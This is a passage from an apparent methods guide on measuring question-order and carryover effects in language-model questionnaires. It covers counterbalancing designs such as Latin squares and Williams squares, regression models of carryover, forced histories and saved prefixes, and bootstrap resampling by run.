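Comparing a model's answers with survey data also favours shared contexts, because people usually answer a questionnaire from start to finish and earlier questions influence their recorded answers. A model that reproduces this influence simulates respondents more accurately. This advantage doesn't carry over to studies of the model's own preferences, where the researcher may want to remove the same influence.

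There is still a reasonable case for batching. Neighbouring items may clarify a vague one, though a researcher can add the same clarification to the shared prompt of every fresh call without including any earlier answers. One could also argue that a chat model always plays a character, and that its earlier answers help it stay in that role. This makes the two kinds of study more alike, but it doesn't provide correct answers to check the model's answers against. If the model agrees in 80% of runs that truth matters more than feelings, it starts the other 20% with the opposite answer, and staying consistent with that answer could lead it to play a different character.

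Researchers could partly test this by giving a model a known set of preferences and checking which design recovers them. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 people's actual Big Five scores in place of their Facebook posts. GPT-4 then reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well for people with low, middling and high scores, but the researchers used only the battery. Repeating the test with one item per call would allow a direct comparison. The test would still be partial because batching may affect an assigned profile, written into every prompt, differently from preferences that a model acquired in training.

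## How should questions be ordered when they share a context?

The order of items in a shared context can change a model's answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, the share of simulated Koreans who used short-form video rose from 33% to 60% when the items were in random rather than fixed order.

An answer can depend on where its item comes in the order (a position effect) and on which items and answers came before it (carryover). Counterbalancing means using a planned set of orders so that each item appears equally often in each position, or equally often after each of the other items. This section reuses the four items from the first section, labeled A (truth matters more than feelings), B (a small lie is fine), C (adults should be free to take risks) and D (the state should stop choices people will regret).

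### One fixed order or many random ones

A fixed order, such as ABCD in every run, requires only one sequence and keeps it the same for every model. But B always comes second, after A, so its average answer combines the model's response to B with the effects of being second and of following A. Repeating the run estimates that average more precisely but doesn't separate these effects.

The simplest alternative is to shuffle the items independently for every run. Over many runs, each item takes each position and follows each other item about equally often. With only a few runs, the orders can be quite uneven. In ten random orders, item A comes before item B five times on average, but about 11% of item pairs will split 8 to 2 or worse.

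Running each random order a second time in reverse, such as CABD and then DBAC, fixes that imbalance. Every item then comes before every other item in exactly half the runs, and each item's average position is the middle of the questionnaire. A steady drift from start to finish therefore affects all items equally, but an effect specific to the first or last position can still affect some items more than others.

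The Korean study compared the two approaches directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 36 items, mostly about media and technology, in the role of 1,141 different people. The items came as a battery, which the model completed three times in a fixed order and once in a random order drawn separately for each person. The repeated fixed-order runs show how much the results vary by chance. Four of the eight services moved further than that:

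| Service | Fixed order (% using it) | Random order (%) | Real survey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4 | 60.1 | 69.8 |
| Paid content subscription | 40.1 | 49.8 | 22.9 |
| Generative AI | 41.1 | 46.9 | 13.8 |
| Social networks | 49.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 |

No service's figure differed by more than 2.8 points between any two fixed-order runs. Random order moved two of these figures closer to the survey and two further away. The average error over all eight services fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, so shuffling alone doesn't make the answers accurate.

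The study suggests that the short-form video figure was low in the fixed order partly because the item came right after questions about streaming services and YouTube. The averages from the random orders can't confirm this alone, because those orders changed all 36 positions at once. The model was also playing assigned roles, so its own stated preferences may not shift by the same amount.

### Keeping topics together

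Many questionnaires group their items by topic, and a researcher may want to keep that structure. In the example, A and B form a block about honesty, and C and D a block about freedom. There are three ways to shuffle them:

- Shuffling only within blocks gives four orders: ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC. The honesty items always come first, so topic and position remain confounded.
- Shuffling only the blocks gives two orders, ABCD and CDAB. Each topic comes first once, but B always follows A.
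- Shuffling both gives eight orders. Every item takes each position twice and comes before every other item in four orders. But A directly precedes B in four of them and directly precedes C in only one.

Blocks therefore keep related items close together even when the order within each block is random. That could matter for models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, because Sandhan and colleagues found these models' self-descriptions especially sensitive to grouping by trait. Giving each block its own context would keep questions on one topic from affecting answers on another, but not from affecting later answers on the same topic.

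### From all permutations to a Latin square

Four items have 24 possible orders. If a researcher runs all of them, each item appears six times in each position and six times directly after each other item. Every possible sequence of earlier questions of a given length also occurs equally often. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, so running them all is practical only for very short questionnaires.

A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are items. It is a set of orders in which every item appears exactly once in every position, and the easiest way to build one is to move the first item to the end each time:

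ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC

The four orders balance each question's position but not which question comes before it. B directly follows A in three of them, while A never directly follows B. If reading about truth makes a model less tolerant of small lies, B's average includes that effect from three of the four runs, whereas B can affect A in only one.

### Building a Williams design for four items

A Williams design is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which every item also directly follows every other item equally often. The statistician E. J. Williams described the method in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (1949), for experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same material. According to the paper, n treatments need n orders if n is even and 2n if n is odd.

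To construct the design for four items, imagine the letters in a circle, with A following D.

1. Start at A and alternate between the next unused letter going forward and the next one going backward. This gives A, then B, then D, then C.
2. Count the forward steps between neighbours. From A to B is one step, from B to D is two, and from D through A and B to C is three. Each possible step size occurs once.
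3. Move every letter in ABDC one place forward around the circle, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A. The result is BCAD.
4. Repeat the move twice more to get CDBA and DACB.

Each column of the resulting square contains all four letters, so position is balanced. The neighbours are as follows:

| Order | First to second | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
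| ABDC | A→B | B→D | D→C |
| BCAD | B→C | C→A | A→D |
| CDBA | C→D | D→B | B→A |
| DACB | D→A | A→C | C→B |

There are 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of different items, and each occurs exactly once. The method works because moving a pair around the circle preserves its step size. Moving A→B therefore produces all four one-step pairs, moving B→D all four two-step pairs, and moving D→C all four three-step pairs.

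The square also puts every item before every other item in exactly two of the four orders, because CDBA is ABDC in reverse and DACB is BCAD in reverse. The same construction produces this balance for any even number of items.

### Why an odd number usually takes twice as many orders

With five items, the neighbours in the starting order would have to be one, two, three and four steps apart, in some sequence. Those steps add up to ten, or two full turns of a circle of five items, so the order would end on the item it started with. That is impossible because each item appears only once. The same problem arises with any odd number of items, because the steps always add up to a whole number of turns. With four items, the steps add up to six, or one and a half turns, so the order ends on the opposite side of the circle from where it started.

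The usual solution is to use two starting orders. The zigzag for five items is ABECD, with steps of one, three, three and one. Its reverse, DCEBA, has steps of four, two, two and four. Together, the two orders contain each step size from one to four twice. Shifting both orders around the circle one place at a time produces ten orders, in which each ordered pair of neighbours occurs twice.

With three items, the design includes all six possible orders. *Ptolemy* (2026) used them to compare three computer interfaces with 12 human participants. Two people received each order, so each interface appeared in each position four times.

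Some odd numbers of items don't need the second square. The argument about the circle applies only to squares made by shifting one starting order, and other arrangements can avoid the problem. Ollis (2019) notes in *Roman and Vatican Crossover Designs* that a single neighbour-balanced square exists for every number of items that isn't prime. Nine orders are therefore enough for nine items, and 57 orders are enough for the 57-item values questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used.

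### Earlier items stay in view

Balancing immediate neighbours makes sense if a question's influence fades after the next one. But a language model can attend to every earlier question and answer in its context. In an order of n questions, only 2/n of all pairs are neighbours, which is 20% with ten questions and less than 6% with 36.

Some evidence suggests that a model's answers depend on more distant items as well as the last one. As Sandhan and colleagues left more of the earlier questions in the context, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores kept moving towards those it got with the full history.

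If an earlier item had the same effect at any distance, it would be enough for each item to come before every other in half the orders, as in the four-item square. But the effect may well weaken with distance, and a Williams design can leave out some ordered pairs at a given distance. For six items, the zigzag gives ABFCED, and five moves around the circle bring the total to six orders. Together these contain 24 pairs of items two places apart, but only 12 of the 30 possible ordered pairs are among them, each appearing twice. The other 18 never occur at that distance.

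A different starting order can improve this without adding runs. One of Ollis's examples, written in letters, is AEFCBD. Its six shifted versions still balance immediate neighbours, but now 24 different pairs stand two places apart, each once. No pair occurs twice at the same distance, which makes this what mathematicians call a "Vatican" square, as defined in *Infinite Latin Squares* (2018). The definition doesn't require every pair to occur at every distance, because a finite square doesn't have enough places for that.

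Ollis reports that one such square exists whenever the number of items plus one is prime. There is a simple recipe for it in *Asymptotically Optimal and Near-optimal Aperiodic Quasi-Complementary Sequence Sets Based on Florentine Rectangles* (2020), a mathematical paper on sequences. Write out the multiplication table for the numbers 1 to p − 1, where p is the prime, and replace each product with its remainder after division by p. For p = 5, the rows are:

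1 2 3 4
2 4 1 3
3 1 4 2
4 3 2 1

As letters, these are ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. The recipe also works for the 36 items of the Korean panel, because 37 is prime, and for the PVQ-40, because 41 is prime.

The table gives the smallest number of orders these constructions provide. The last row is for designs in which every item directly follows every ordered pair of other items.

| What the orders balance | 4 items | 5 items | 9 items | 10 items | 36 items |
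|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only (Latin square) | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 36 |
| Position and immediate neighbours | 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 36 |
| Position and pairs at every distance | 4 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 36 |
| The two preceding items together | 12 | 20 | 72 | 90 | 1,260 |

The last row matters because two earlier items can together have an effect that neither has alone. For instance, a model that has just answered A and C may treat D as a question about honesty towards adults as well as about freedom. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950) reports designs that balance such pairs with n(n − 1) orders. Four items form 24 ordered triples, and each order contains two of them consecutively, so balancing them takes 12 orders.

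Only the full set of permutations balances every possible history. With a long questionnaire, the simplest way to sample a wide range of histories is to use many random orders. For the same number of runs, random orders balance neighbours less evenly than a Williams design does. In 36 random orders of 36 items, for example, about 36% of the ordered neighbour pairs would never occur, whereas a Williams design includes them all. In the 1,141 random orders of the Korean experiment, each ordered neighbour pair should have occurred about 32 times.

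A researcher can also combine the two approaches by building several squares and randomly assigning items to the letters in each one. Each square stays balanced and adds new combinations of earlier items.

All these designs balance the order of the questions, but they don't balance the model's answers. If a model agrees with question A in 95% of runs, the questions after A nearly always follow an "agree", whatever order the researcher chooses, so the effect of reading A is still confounded with the effect of having agreed with it.

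### What averaging over orders leaves behind

Counterbalancing spreads influences evenly over the items but doesn't subtract them. Take an item i in position p of a battery with order o. Apart from random noise, its answer can be written as

y = μ_i + β + π_p + c_io

Here μ_i is the average answer in a fresh context and β is the shift that comes from the batch as a whole, for example because the model recognises a questionnaire. The position effect is π_p, and c_io is the carryover from the particular items and answers that came earlier. Averaged over a Latin square, the answer becomes

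μ_i + β + (average position effect) + (average carryover onto item i)

The average position effect is the same for every item, so it cancels when the researcher compares items. Averaging over orders does not reduce the shift β, because β is the same in every order. This fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that the batch-size shift remained when they shuffled the questions.

A battery shows all its items at once, so in all 24 orders the model reads A, C and D before it rates B. The order changes only where those questions appear and which of them the model has already answered when it rates B.

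Suppose B averages 3.2 in fresh contexts, and 2.8, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.6 in the four positions of a counterbalanced battery. The battery's average is 2.7, half a point below the fresh average. A researcher who compared only the positions would find a difference of at most 0.2 and might conclude that the context hardly matters.

The first item in a sequential questionnaire has a fresh context. B might average 3.2, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6 in the four positions, or 2.85 overall. The overall average doesn't match B's average in a fresh context or in any other single position. It also depends on the number of items, because B comes first less often in a longer questionnaire.

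Counterbalancing can also distort comparisons between items. In the Clinton–Gore poll that Kang discusses, Gore led by 18 points when each man was rated first but by only 3 when each was rated second. Averaging over the two orders gives Gore 64% and Clinton 53.5%, a gap of 10.5 points. Perfect counterbalancing removed over a third of the 18-point gap.

Ho and Min (2025) explain in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that counterbalancing two conditions gives an unbiased comparison only if the carryover is symmetric, meaning that each condition shifts the other by the same amount on average. In the poll, Clinton's rating rose by 7 points in second place while Gore's fell by 8. If both had fallen by 8, the gap would have been 18 points in both positions.

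Ho and Min point out that nobody can check this symmetry in advance. Measuring carryover on a second answer requires knowing what the same person would have said at that moment without the first question. A counterbalanced study of people never observes that answer, but a researcher can get it from a language model by asking the second question in a fresh context. They also propose washout periods, breaks that let the effects of an earlier condition wear off. A fresh context removes those effects completely.

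The results for each order are therefore worth reporting alongside the average. Kang proposes scoring a pair of questions for order sensitivity by adding the sizes of the two shifts. For Clinton and Gore, the score is 7 + 8 = 15 points, even though the shifts nearly cancel when added with their signs.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* shows how averaging across question orders can hide an order effect. In that 2026 study, models simulated respondents to a survey experiment on affordable housing, with questions about nearby and distant housing in random order. When the researchers pooled the two orders, a Qwen model matched people on the main measure of how distance affected responses. But the model's result differed by 0.367 between the orders, while the human result differed by 0.036, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They didn't test the model's shift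 directly against the human one, so the study doesn't establish that the model was more sensitive to order than people are.

### Options and labels have an order too

A Williams design can order anything that appears in a sequence, including the answer options within an item. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) used one to order a list of ten schools of therapy. Sixteen models, each in the role of an experienced clinical supervisor, read 15 invented patient cases and chose a school from the list to interpret each case. The researchers presented the list in the ten orders of a Williams square, three times each, for 30 runs per case, 450 per model and 7,200 planned responses in total.

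The models saw all ten schools as options in one prompt and didn't give a separate answer to each. The square controlled each school's place in the list, but there were no earlier answers to carry over, so the design doesn't show how well ten orders would control carryover in a sequential questionnaire.

The procedure can be used for questionnaires. Every model received the same ten orders for every case, so differences between models couldn't come from different sets of orders. The researchers checked beforehand that the instructions were identical, byte for byte, apart from the list. A ten-item questionnaire using the same plan would produce 30 answers per item, three in each position. Since 11 is prime, ten orders would also be enough for a square balanced at every distance.

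Lost responses can leave some question orders with less data than others. In the study, forty responses were still missing after repeated attempts, all from one continuous stretch of the run sequence, probably because of a temporary fault at the provider. If a program sends all the runs for one order together, a fault like this could remove most of that order's data. Shuffling the runs spreads the losses across orders. A refusal in the middle of a sequential questionnaire is also a problem, because the later items then follow a refusal instead of a rating.

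Studies of item order also have to separate its effect from that of the words and labels that go with each item. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two short documents, an older guideline and a recent update. The documents recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and the model was asked to choose one. It had no assigned role, but the task concerned conflicting sources rather than its own values.

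If "Waterfall" always belongs to the update, a preference for the word looks like a preference for recent information, even when the documents are swapped. Fitch therefore used four versions, which combined both document orders with both assignments of the words. Suppose the model favours "Waterfall" by 0.8 on the log-odds scale wherever it appears, and recency adds 0.3 in favour of the word in the update. Averaged over the two document orders, the model's preference for "Waterfall" is 1.1 when that word is in the update and 0.5 when it is in the guideline. Half the difference is 0.3, the effect of recency.

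In pilot tests without this counterbalancing, reported in an appendix, the model's preference for certain words produced an artificial swing of 1.58 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by almost five. If 1.58 is a full swing, it is about three times the difference between first and last place. Fitch calls it six times as large as the position effect, but the figure used for that effect, 0.265, is only half the difference between first and last place. Fitch also warns that the pilot data didn't meet the study's publication standard, so the 1.58 is best treated as an illustration.

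The main experiment supports a more secure conclusion for questionnaires, that a researcher can't measure a position effect with one prompt and subtract it from answers to another. The model favoured the first document in all ten test conditions, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold with the wording of the documents.

For value items, the equivalent precaution is to combine every item order with every option order. Running the four-item Williams square once with the scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and once with it reversed gives eight versions of the questionnaire. A preference for the last option then affects both directions of the scale equally, so the researcher can separate it from the effect of an item's position in the questionnaire.

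## How can carryover be measured?

To measure a context effect, a researcher subtracts each item's average in fresh contexts from its average in a batch. In a survey of people, only the first item a person answers is unaffected by earlier items, so a baseline for each of 36 items would take 36 groups of respondents. With a model, the researcher only needs to ask each item in separate calls to get these baselines.

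A context effect can also come from the model recognizing that it is being tested or from a question's position, so the researcher has to isolate carryover by comparing contexts that differ in their earlier questions or answers.

### A small average can hide large effects

Take item B (a small lie is fine if it saves a friend from hurt) in a sequential questionnaire with A, C and D. These averages, on the scale from 1 to 5, are invented:

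| Item directly before B | Average answer to B | Difference from fresh |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh context) | 3.2 | – |
| A | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| D | 3.3 | +0.1 |

If A, C and D precede B equally often, the average carryover is (0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.1. A researcher who reports only that figure will conclude that context hardly matters, even though the answer to B is 0.6 higher after A than after C. B's overall average in a counterbalanced questionnaire shows even less of the effect, because B comes first in a quarter of the runs. That average is 3.275, only 0.075 above the fresh average.

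The differences in the table could also come from B's position. In the four-item Williams square built earlier, B is always second when it follows A, third when it follows D and fourth when it follows C. The +0.4 could therefore be an effect of A or of coming second, and repeating the same square can't show which. Running all 24 orders separates the two effects, because B then directly follows A twice in each of second, third and fourth place. Longer questionnaires can use random orders, or several squares with the items reassigned to different letters, for the same purpose.

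### Separating item, position and predecessor

A regression can estimate these influences together. In a sequential questionnaire, the answer to item i in run r, at position p and directly after item j, is

y = μ_i + π_p + γ_ij + u_r + e

Here μ_i is the fresh average, π_p the position effect, γ_ij the effect on item i of directly following item j, u_r an offset shared by the answers in that run, and e noise. The position and predecessor terms are zero for fresh calls and for the first item in a run. A battery needs up to n further terms, because even its first answer may differ from the fresh average.

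Because every item after the first has a predecessor, raising all the γ terms by 0.1 and lowering the position effects from second place onwards by 0.1 would leave the predicted answers unchanged. The researcher can choose a single solution by requiring those position effects to average zero. Any shift common to all later items, such as one from recognising the test, then ends up in the γ terms. The gap of 0.6 between following A and following C is therefore better evidence of carryover than the +0.4 alone.

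With n items, there are n(n − 1) predecessor effects, n item averages and n − 2 free position effects. That makes 18 parameters for four items and 1,330 for 36 items, of which 1,260 are predecessor effects.

| Items | Predecessor effects | Answers per ordered pair in 1,000 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 250 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 36 | 1,260 | 28 |
| 57 | 3,192 | 18 |

With 28 answers per pair and the variance of 0.8 used earlier, each pair's average has a standard error of about 0.17. That is too imprecise to distinguish most effects of the size in the example, so the researcher has to pool pairs, for example by estimating a single effect for each kind of pair (items on the same value, on conflicting values or on unrelated values). This works only if the effect is similar across pairs of the same kind.

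Partial pooling keeps an estimate for every pair but moves it towards the overall average, and moves noisier estimates further. If the true effects have a variance of 0.04 across pairs, and each estimate has a sampling variance of 0.04, each estimate moves halfway to the average. If the average effect is 0.1, the estimate of A's effect on B falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the estimate of C's rises from −0.2 to −0.05.

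The regression also leaves out everything before the immediately preceding item, although that text is still in the language model's context. A researcher can instead define γ_ij as the effect of item j appearing anywhere before item i, which requires the same number of terms. But then a steady drift in answers over the questionnaire can't be distinguished from an equal effect of every earlier item, because an item in position p has p − 1 items before it.

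Effects may not simply add up, either. Ho and Min discuss an experiment in which people were told that foreign aid was under 1% of the US federal budget, then asked whether to increase or cut it. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially between people who had already answered the question and people who hadn't. A regression with only additive terms would miss an interaction like this.

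### Observed histories can mislead

A predecessor effect averages over the model's answers to the earlier item. To find out whether the answer itself matters, a researcher might compare ratings of B after the model agrees with A and after it disagrees. Li and colleagues note that one answer shapes the next, and also that answers to questions about the same attitude are strongly correlated. Only the first is carryover, but a shared attitude can produce the same difference in ratings.

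Suppose a researcher uses two wordings of the shared prompt equally often. The model agrees with A in 90% of runs and with B in 70% under the first wording, and with A in 10% and B in 30% under the second. The two answers are independent within each wording, so there is no carryover. But in the combined data, the model agrees with B in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the runs where it agreed with A, and in 34% of the others.

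If every run begins with identical text and the model writes only a rating, its answer to A varies only by chance, and the comparison is fair. The comparison is unfair if the runs differ before A in persona, item order or earlier answers. Reasoning that stays in the context causes the same problem, because what the model writes before it rates A can also affect its rating of B.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three open models repeated a behaviour from one turn to the next. It studied refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (going along with the user), not preferences. Its measure adds the probability that a behaviour recurs after a turn with it to the probability that it stays absent after a turn without it. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across six datasets and was highest for refusals. On one set of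 harmful requests, the models refused in 90% of turns after a refusal and 33% of turns after an answer.

But Simhi and colleagues had arranged the questions so that neighbours were similar. A model might refuse two similar harmful requests even in separate calls. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so their answers to the same question never varied by chance. Persistence was weaker when the researchers shuffled the questions. This would happen if history mattered only within a topic, but also if similar questions were causing the similar answers, and the sum alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

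### Forced histories and saved prefixes

In a forced history, the experimenter writes the earlier answer, so the earlier and later answers can't share a cause. The coupling in *Written Once, Read Differently* is an estimate of carryover based on forced histories.

To explain the results of an ordinary questionnaire, ratings from forced histories need to be weighted by how often the model gives each answer when it isn't forced. Suppose the model agrees with A in 80% of runs, and rates B at 3.7 on average after agreeing and 3.2 after disagreeing. The weighted average is 0.8 × 3.7 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 3.6, as in the table. A simple average of the two ratings would give 3.45 and underestimate the shift. B's average after disagreement equals its fresh average, so merely reading A doesn't seem to raise it.

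Kang's program tests pairs of two-option questions. It asks one question and records the probability of each answer. It then writes each answer into its own copy of the conversation, asks the other question in both copies, and averages the results, weighted by the recorded probabilities. It repeats the process with the questions reversed. Even very unlikely answers get their own copy, but they contribute little to the average.

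An inserted answer may still be one the model would never give at that point. Branching from a saved prefix avoids this. The researcher runs a questionnaire normally up to some point, say through C and D, and saves the whole text. In some copies the researcher then asks B, and in others asks A first, lets the model answer, and then asks B. All the copies have the same history up to the branch, so any average difference in the answers to B comes from adding A and the model's answer to it. Branching only requires resending the saved text, along with any reasoning the model would normally see.

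The result applies only to that prefix, so the researcher needs to repeat the procedure with many prefixes. The computing setup should also stay the same in every branch. In a later check, Kang found that generating many sequences at once on newer software could distort the sampled answers, while generating one at a time didn't.

Researchers can also change one detail of a saved conversation and replay it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models respond to pressure, reversed the order of the first turn's answer options but kept the text of the committed answer the same. Five of 60 comparisons showed a clear change, none larger than 8.5 percentage points.

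### When counterbalancing recovers an effect

If A and B come in both orders equally often, the average difference between them is

(μ_A − μ_B) + ½(shift in A after B − shift in B after A)

The second part disappears only if the shifts are equal, and counterbalancing assumes they are. Ho and Min add that any change over time must also affect both conditions equally. In a questionnaire, this means that coming second must have the same effect on A as on B.

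One suggested rough check is to compare the difference between two items when they are asked first with the difference when they are asked second. A gap between these differences may be due to chance, and opposite biases can cancel and make the differences match. With a language model, a better check is to compare each item with its own average in fresh contexts, which shows both shifts directly.

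Ho and Min also propose choosing the second condition at random, whatever the first was. In a counterbalanced pair, the first item determines the second, so their effects are hard to separate. A researcher working with a model can choose the history and the target item independently, and can leave some histories empty.

A researcher who wants to know how items behave in a particular set of orders doesn't need to assume symmetry. The assumption matters when the researcher uses the batched average in place of the fresh-context average.

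### Why testing for carryover first backfires

Medical researchers have dealt with carryover for decades in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in turn. Half receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. Senn (2020) explains in *Testing Times* a two-stage procedure that was once standard for these trials.

The statistician first compares the two groups' total results over both periods. Every patient has received both treatments, so a difference between the totals may mean that one treatment carries over more than the other. If the difference is statistically significant, the statistician compares the treatments using only the first period. Otherwise, the statistician uses both periods.

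This procedure is flawed because a difference in totals can also come from chance. If one group happens to contain sicker patients, both its total and its first-period result will be worse. The procedure therefore switches to the first-period comparison when that comparison is most likely to be misleading. If a patient's two results correlate at ρ, the carryover estimate and the first-period estimate correlate at √((1 + ρ)/2). For ρ = 0.7 this is 0.92, the same correlation Senn found in a simulation.

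Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, about as many as expected at its 10% threshold. The full procedure gave a significant treatment difference in 91 of the 1,000 trials, compared with about 50 expected at the 5% level. Of the 99 trials with a significant carryover test, 48 also had a significant first-period comparison.

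Senn credits a 1989 paper by Peter Freeman with exposing the problem. In *Viewpoint* (2022), Senn reports still encountering the procedure more than thirty years later. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, for instance, describes a plan to run two tests for carryover and analyze only the first-period data if either was significant.

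Modelling the carryover instead doesn't fix the simplest crossover design. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* points out that such a trial can't identify carryover without further assumptions. In its simulations, leaving carryover out of the model when it was present biased the treatment estimate, while including it gave no more statistical power than analysing the first period alone. Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, concludes that "adequate washout is the only defence against carry-over", and a fresh context gives a language model a complete washout.

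A researcher could make the same mistake with a model by testing for an order effect and using only the first-position answers if the test is significant. Runs don't differ in how sick they are, as patients do, but the estimated order effect and the first-position estimate would still correlate at 0.71 if answers within a run were unrelated, and at 0.79 if those answers correlated at 0.25. It is safer to decide in advance whether the study needs fresh or batched averages, and to report the context effect with its uncertainty whether or not it is significant.

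### An equality that repetition also satisfies

Researchers have also checked how often two answers disagree, looking for signs of a particular mechanism. The best-known example is the Clinton–Gore poll. According to *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, the poll had 1,002 respondents, half for each question order. If the halves are treated as simple random samples, each shift has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so Clinton's 7-point rise and Gore's 8-point fall are unlikely to be due to chance.

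Kang notes that, despite those shifts, the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was almost the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225). The "QQ equality" (for "quantum question") states that these two shares are equal. It follows from a psychological model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, and earlier researchers found that it held closely across 72 sets of human data. One poll of this size is weak evidence for the equality, because the standard error of the difference between the shares is about 0.026.

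The equality also follows from the simple copying model described earlier, in which a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r. The two answers can disagree only when no copying takes place, so the probability of disagreement is

(1 − r) × [p_A(1 − p_B) + (1 − p_A)p_B]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of yes when each question comes first. Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged. With the earlier figures of 80%, 50% and 0.2, the answers disagree in 40% of cases in either order, even though each question's average changes when it comes second. Satisfying the equality therefore can't show that a model uses the quantum mechanism, and it certainly doesn't show that order has no effect.

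The equality also applies only to yes-or-no answers, so a researcher can't use this simple test directly on value ratings from 1 to 5. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* presents new models needed to extend the approach to rating scales.

### Check the spread and swap the labels

Kang tried the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with 18 pairs: ten from historical surveys, three more that reused historical pairs with the names changed, and five new ones. In the main experiment, the model judged the questions without an assigned role. Thirteen pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it. These counts come from one small model, and Kang limits the claim to that model.

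Those counts mean little because of the near-certain answers mentioned earlier. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer gets over 99% probability in more than half of the pair's measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Giving the model the role of a survey respondent didn't fix this, but it greatly changed other results. For one pair, the difference between the two disagreement rates went from −0.01 to −1.00, the lowest possible value.

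One pair of questions shows how a saturated model can pass the test trivially. With question B first, the model always answered no to both. With A first, it answered yes to both with probability 39% and no to both with probability 61%. The two answers always matched in both orders, so the equality held, even though asking A first raised the yes rate for each question by 39 points.

Kang's technical checks had all passed. The program read the right answer tokens, the model put almost no probability on other tokens, and sampled answers matched the recorded probabilities. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the data can distinguish one mechanism from another.

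Saturation also affects rating scales. If the model gives an item 5 out of 5 in every fresh call, carryover can't push the rating up, and a downward push will show only if it is strong enough to change some of the sampled answers. An estimated carryover of zero for such an item is weak evidence about carryover on items with less extreme answers. The researcher should look at the spread of fresh answers before interpreting any effect. Mixing personas or models adds spread, but as Kang points out, that spread reflects differences between those respondents rather than chance variation in one.

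Swapping answer labels is just as important. For one of Kang's pairs, the disagreement rate was 56 points lower with A first than with B first when the options had one set of letters. When the letters were swapped, it was 92 points higher with A first. The average of the two differences was 18 points higher, which is far from either result. Balancing the labels keeps a preference for one letter from counting as a preference for one answer, but readers need the separate results to judge whether the average is meaningful.

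Option order needs the same treatment. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gpt-5-mini favoured the option listed last by 23.3 percentage points when the question called for yes or no, but favoured the option listed first by 15.8 points when the model restated its view openly. A correction estimated with one answer format could therefore increase the error with another.

### Resample runs, not answers

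Answers from the same run share a history and often an offset, so they aren't independent. Suppose a researcher gives ten items in each of 50 runs, and the variances are again 0.2 for the offset and 0.6 for the noise. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8/500) = 0.04 for their average. The correct figure is √((0.2 + 0.6/10)/50) = 0.07, because there are only 50 independent offsets.

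For the difference between two items in the same runs, treating the answers as independent makes the standard error too large instead of too small. It gives 0.18, but the correct value is 0.15 because the offset cancels out.

A bootstrap that resamples whole runs handles both cases. The program draws 50 runs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten answers from each. It recalculates every effect, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If the study uses a planned set of question orders, the program should draw separately within each order to keep the orders balanced. Fresh calls are runs of one item, so the program can resample them individually.

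The unit to resample depends on what else the answers share. When many branches continue from one saved prefix, the unit is the prefix. *Written Once, Read Differently* resamples entities, such as chess, because each one appears in 30 pairs of questions. Repeated runs barely vary at temperature zero, so uncertainty has to be estimated from different question orders and prompt wordings.

All the estimated effects on an item also depend on the same fresh average. If B's fresh average is too low by 0.1, the estimated effects of A, C and D on B will all be too high by 0.1. It is therefore better to collect more fresh answers for each item than batched answers for each pair.

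Testing many pairs will turn up some apparent effects by chance. With 36 items and no carryover, a 5% threshold would flag about 63 of the 1,260 ordered pairs. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Instead of the usual 2.0 standard errors from zero, an effect then has to be about 2.9 away with 12 pairs and 4.1 with 1,260.

In the worked example, with 40 answers to B after A and 200 fresh answers to B, the +0.4 effect would have a standard error of 0.155. It would be 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is enough to pass an uncorrected test but not one corrected for 12 pairs. With 100 answers after A, it would be 3.7 standard errors from zero, which is enough to pass the correction for 12 pairs but not for 1,260 pairs. Effects that pass are likely to be overestimates, because some pass only when chance makes them look larger,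 so the researcher should estimate them again from new runs.

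## What does each design cost?

To measure a context effect, a researcher needs both fresh calls and many runs of the batched questionnaire, so costs add up quickly. Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output (the text a model writes) than for input (the text it reads).

### Input tokens for forty items

Let the questionnaire have n items of q tokens each, a shared prompt of P tokens and answers of a tokens each.

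- In fresh contexts, every call contains the shared prompt and one item, which makes n(P + q) input tokens in total.
- A battery contains the shared prompt once and every item once, or P + nq tokens.
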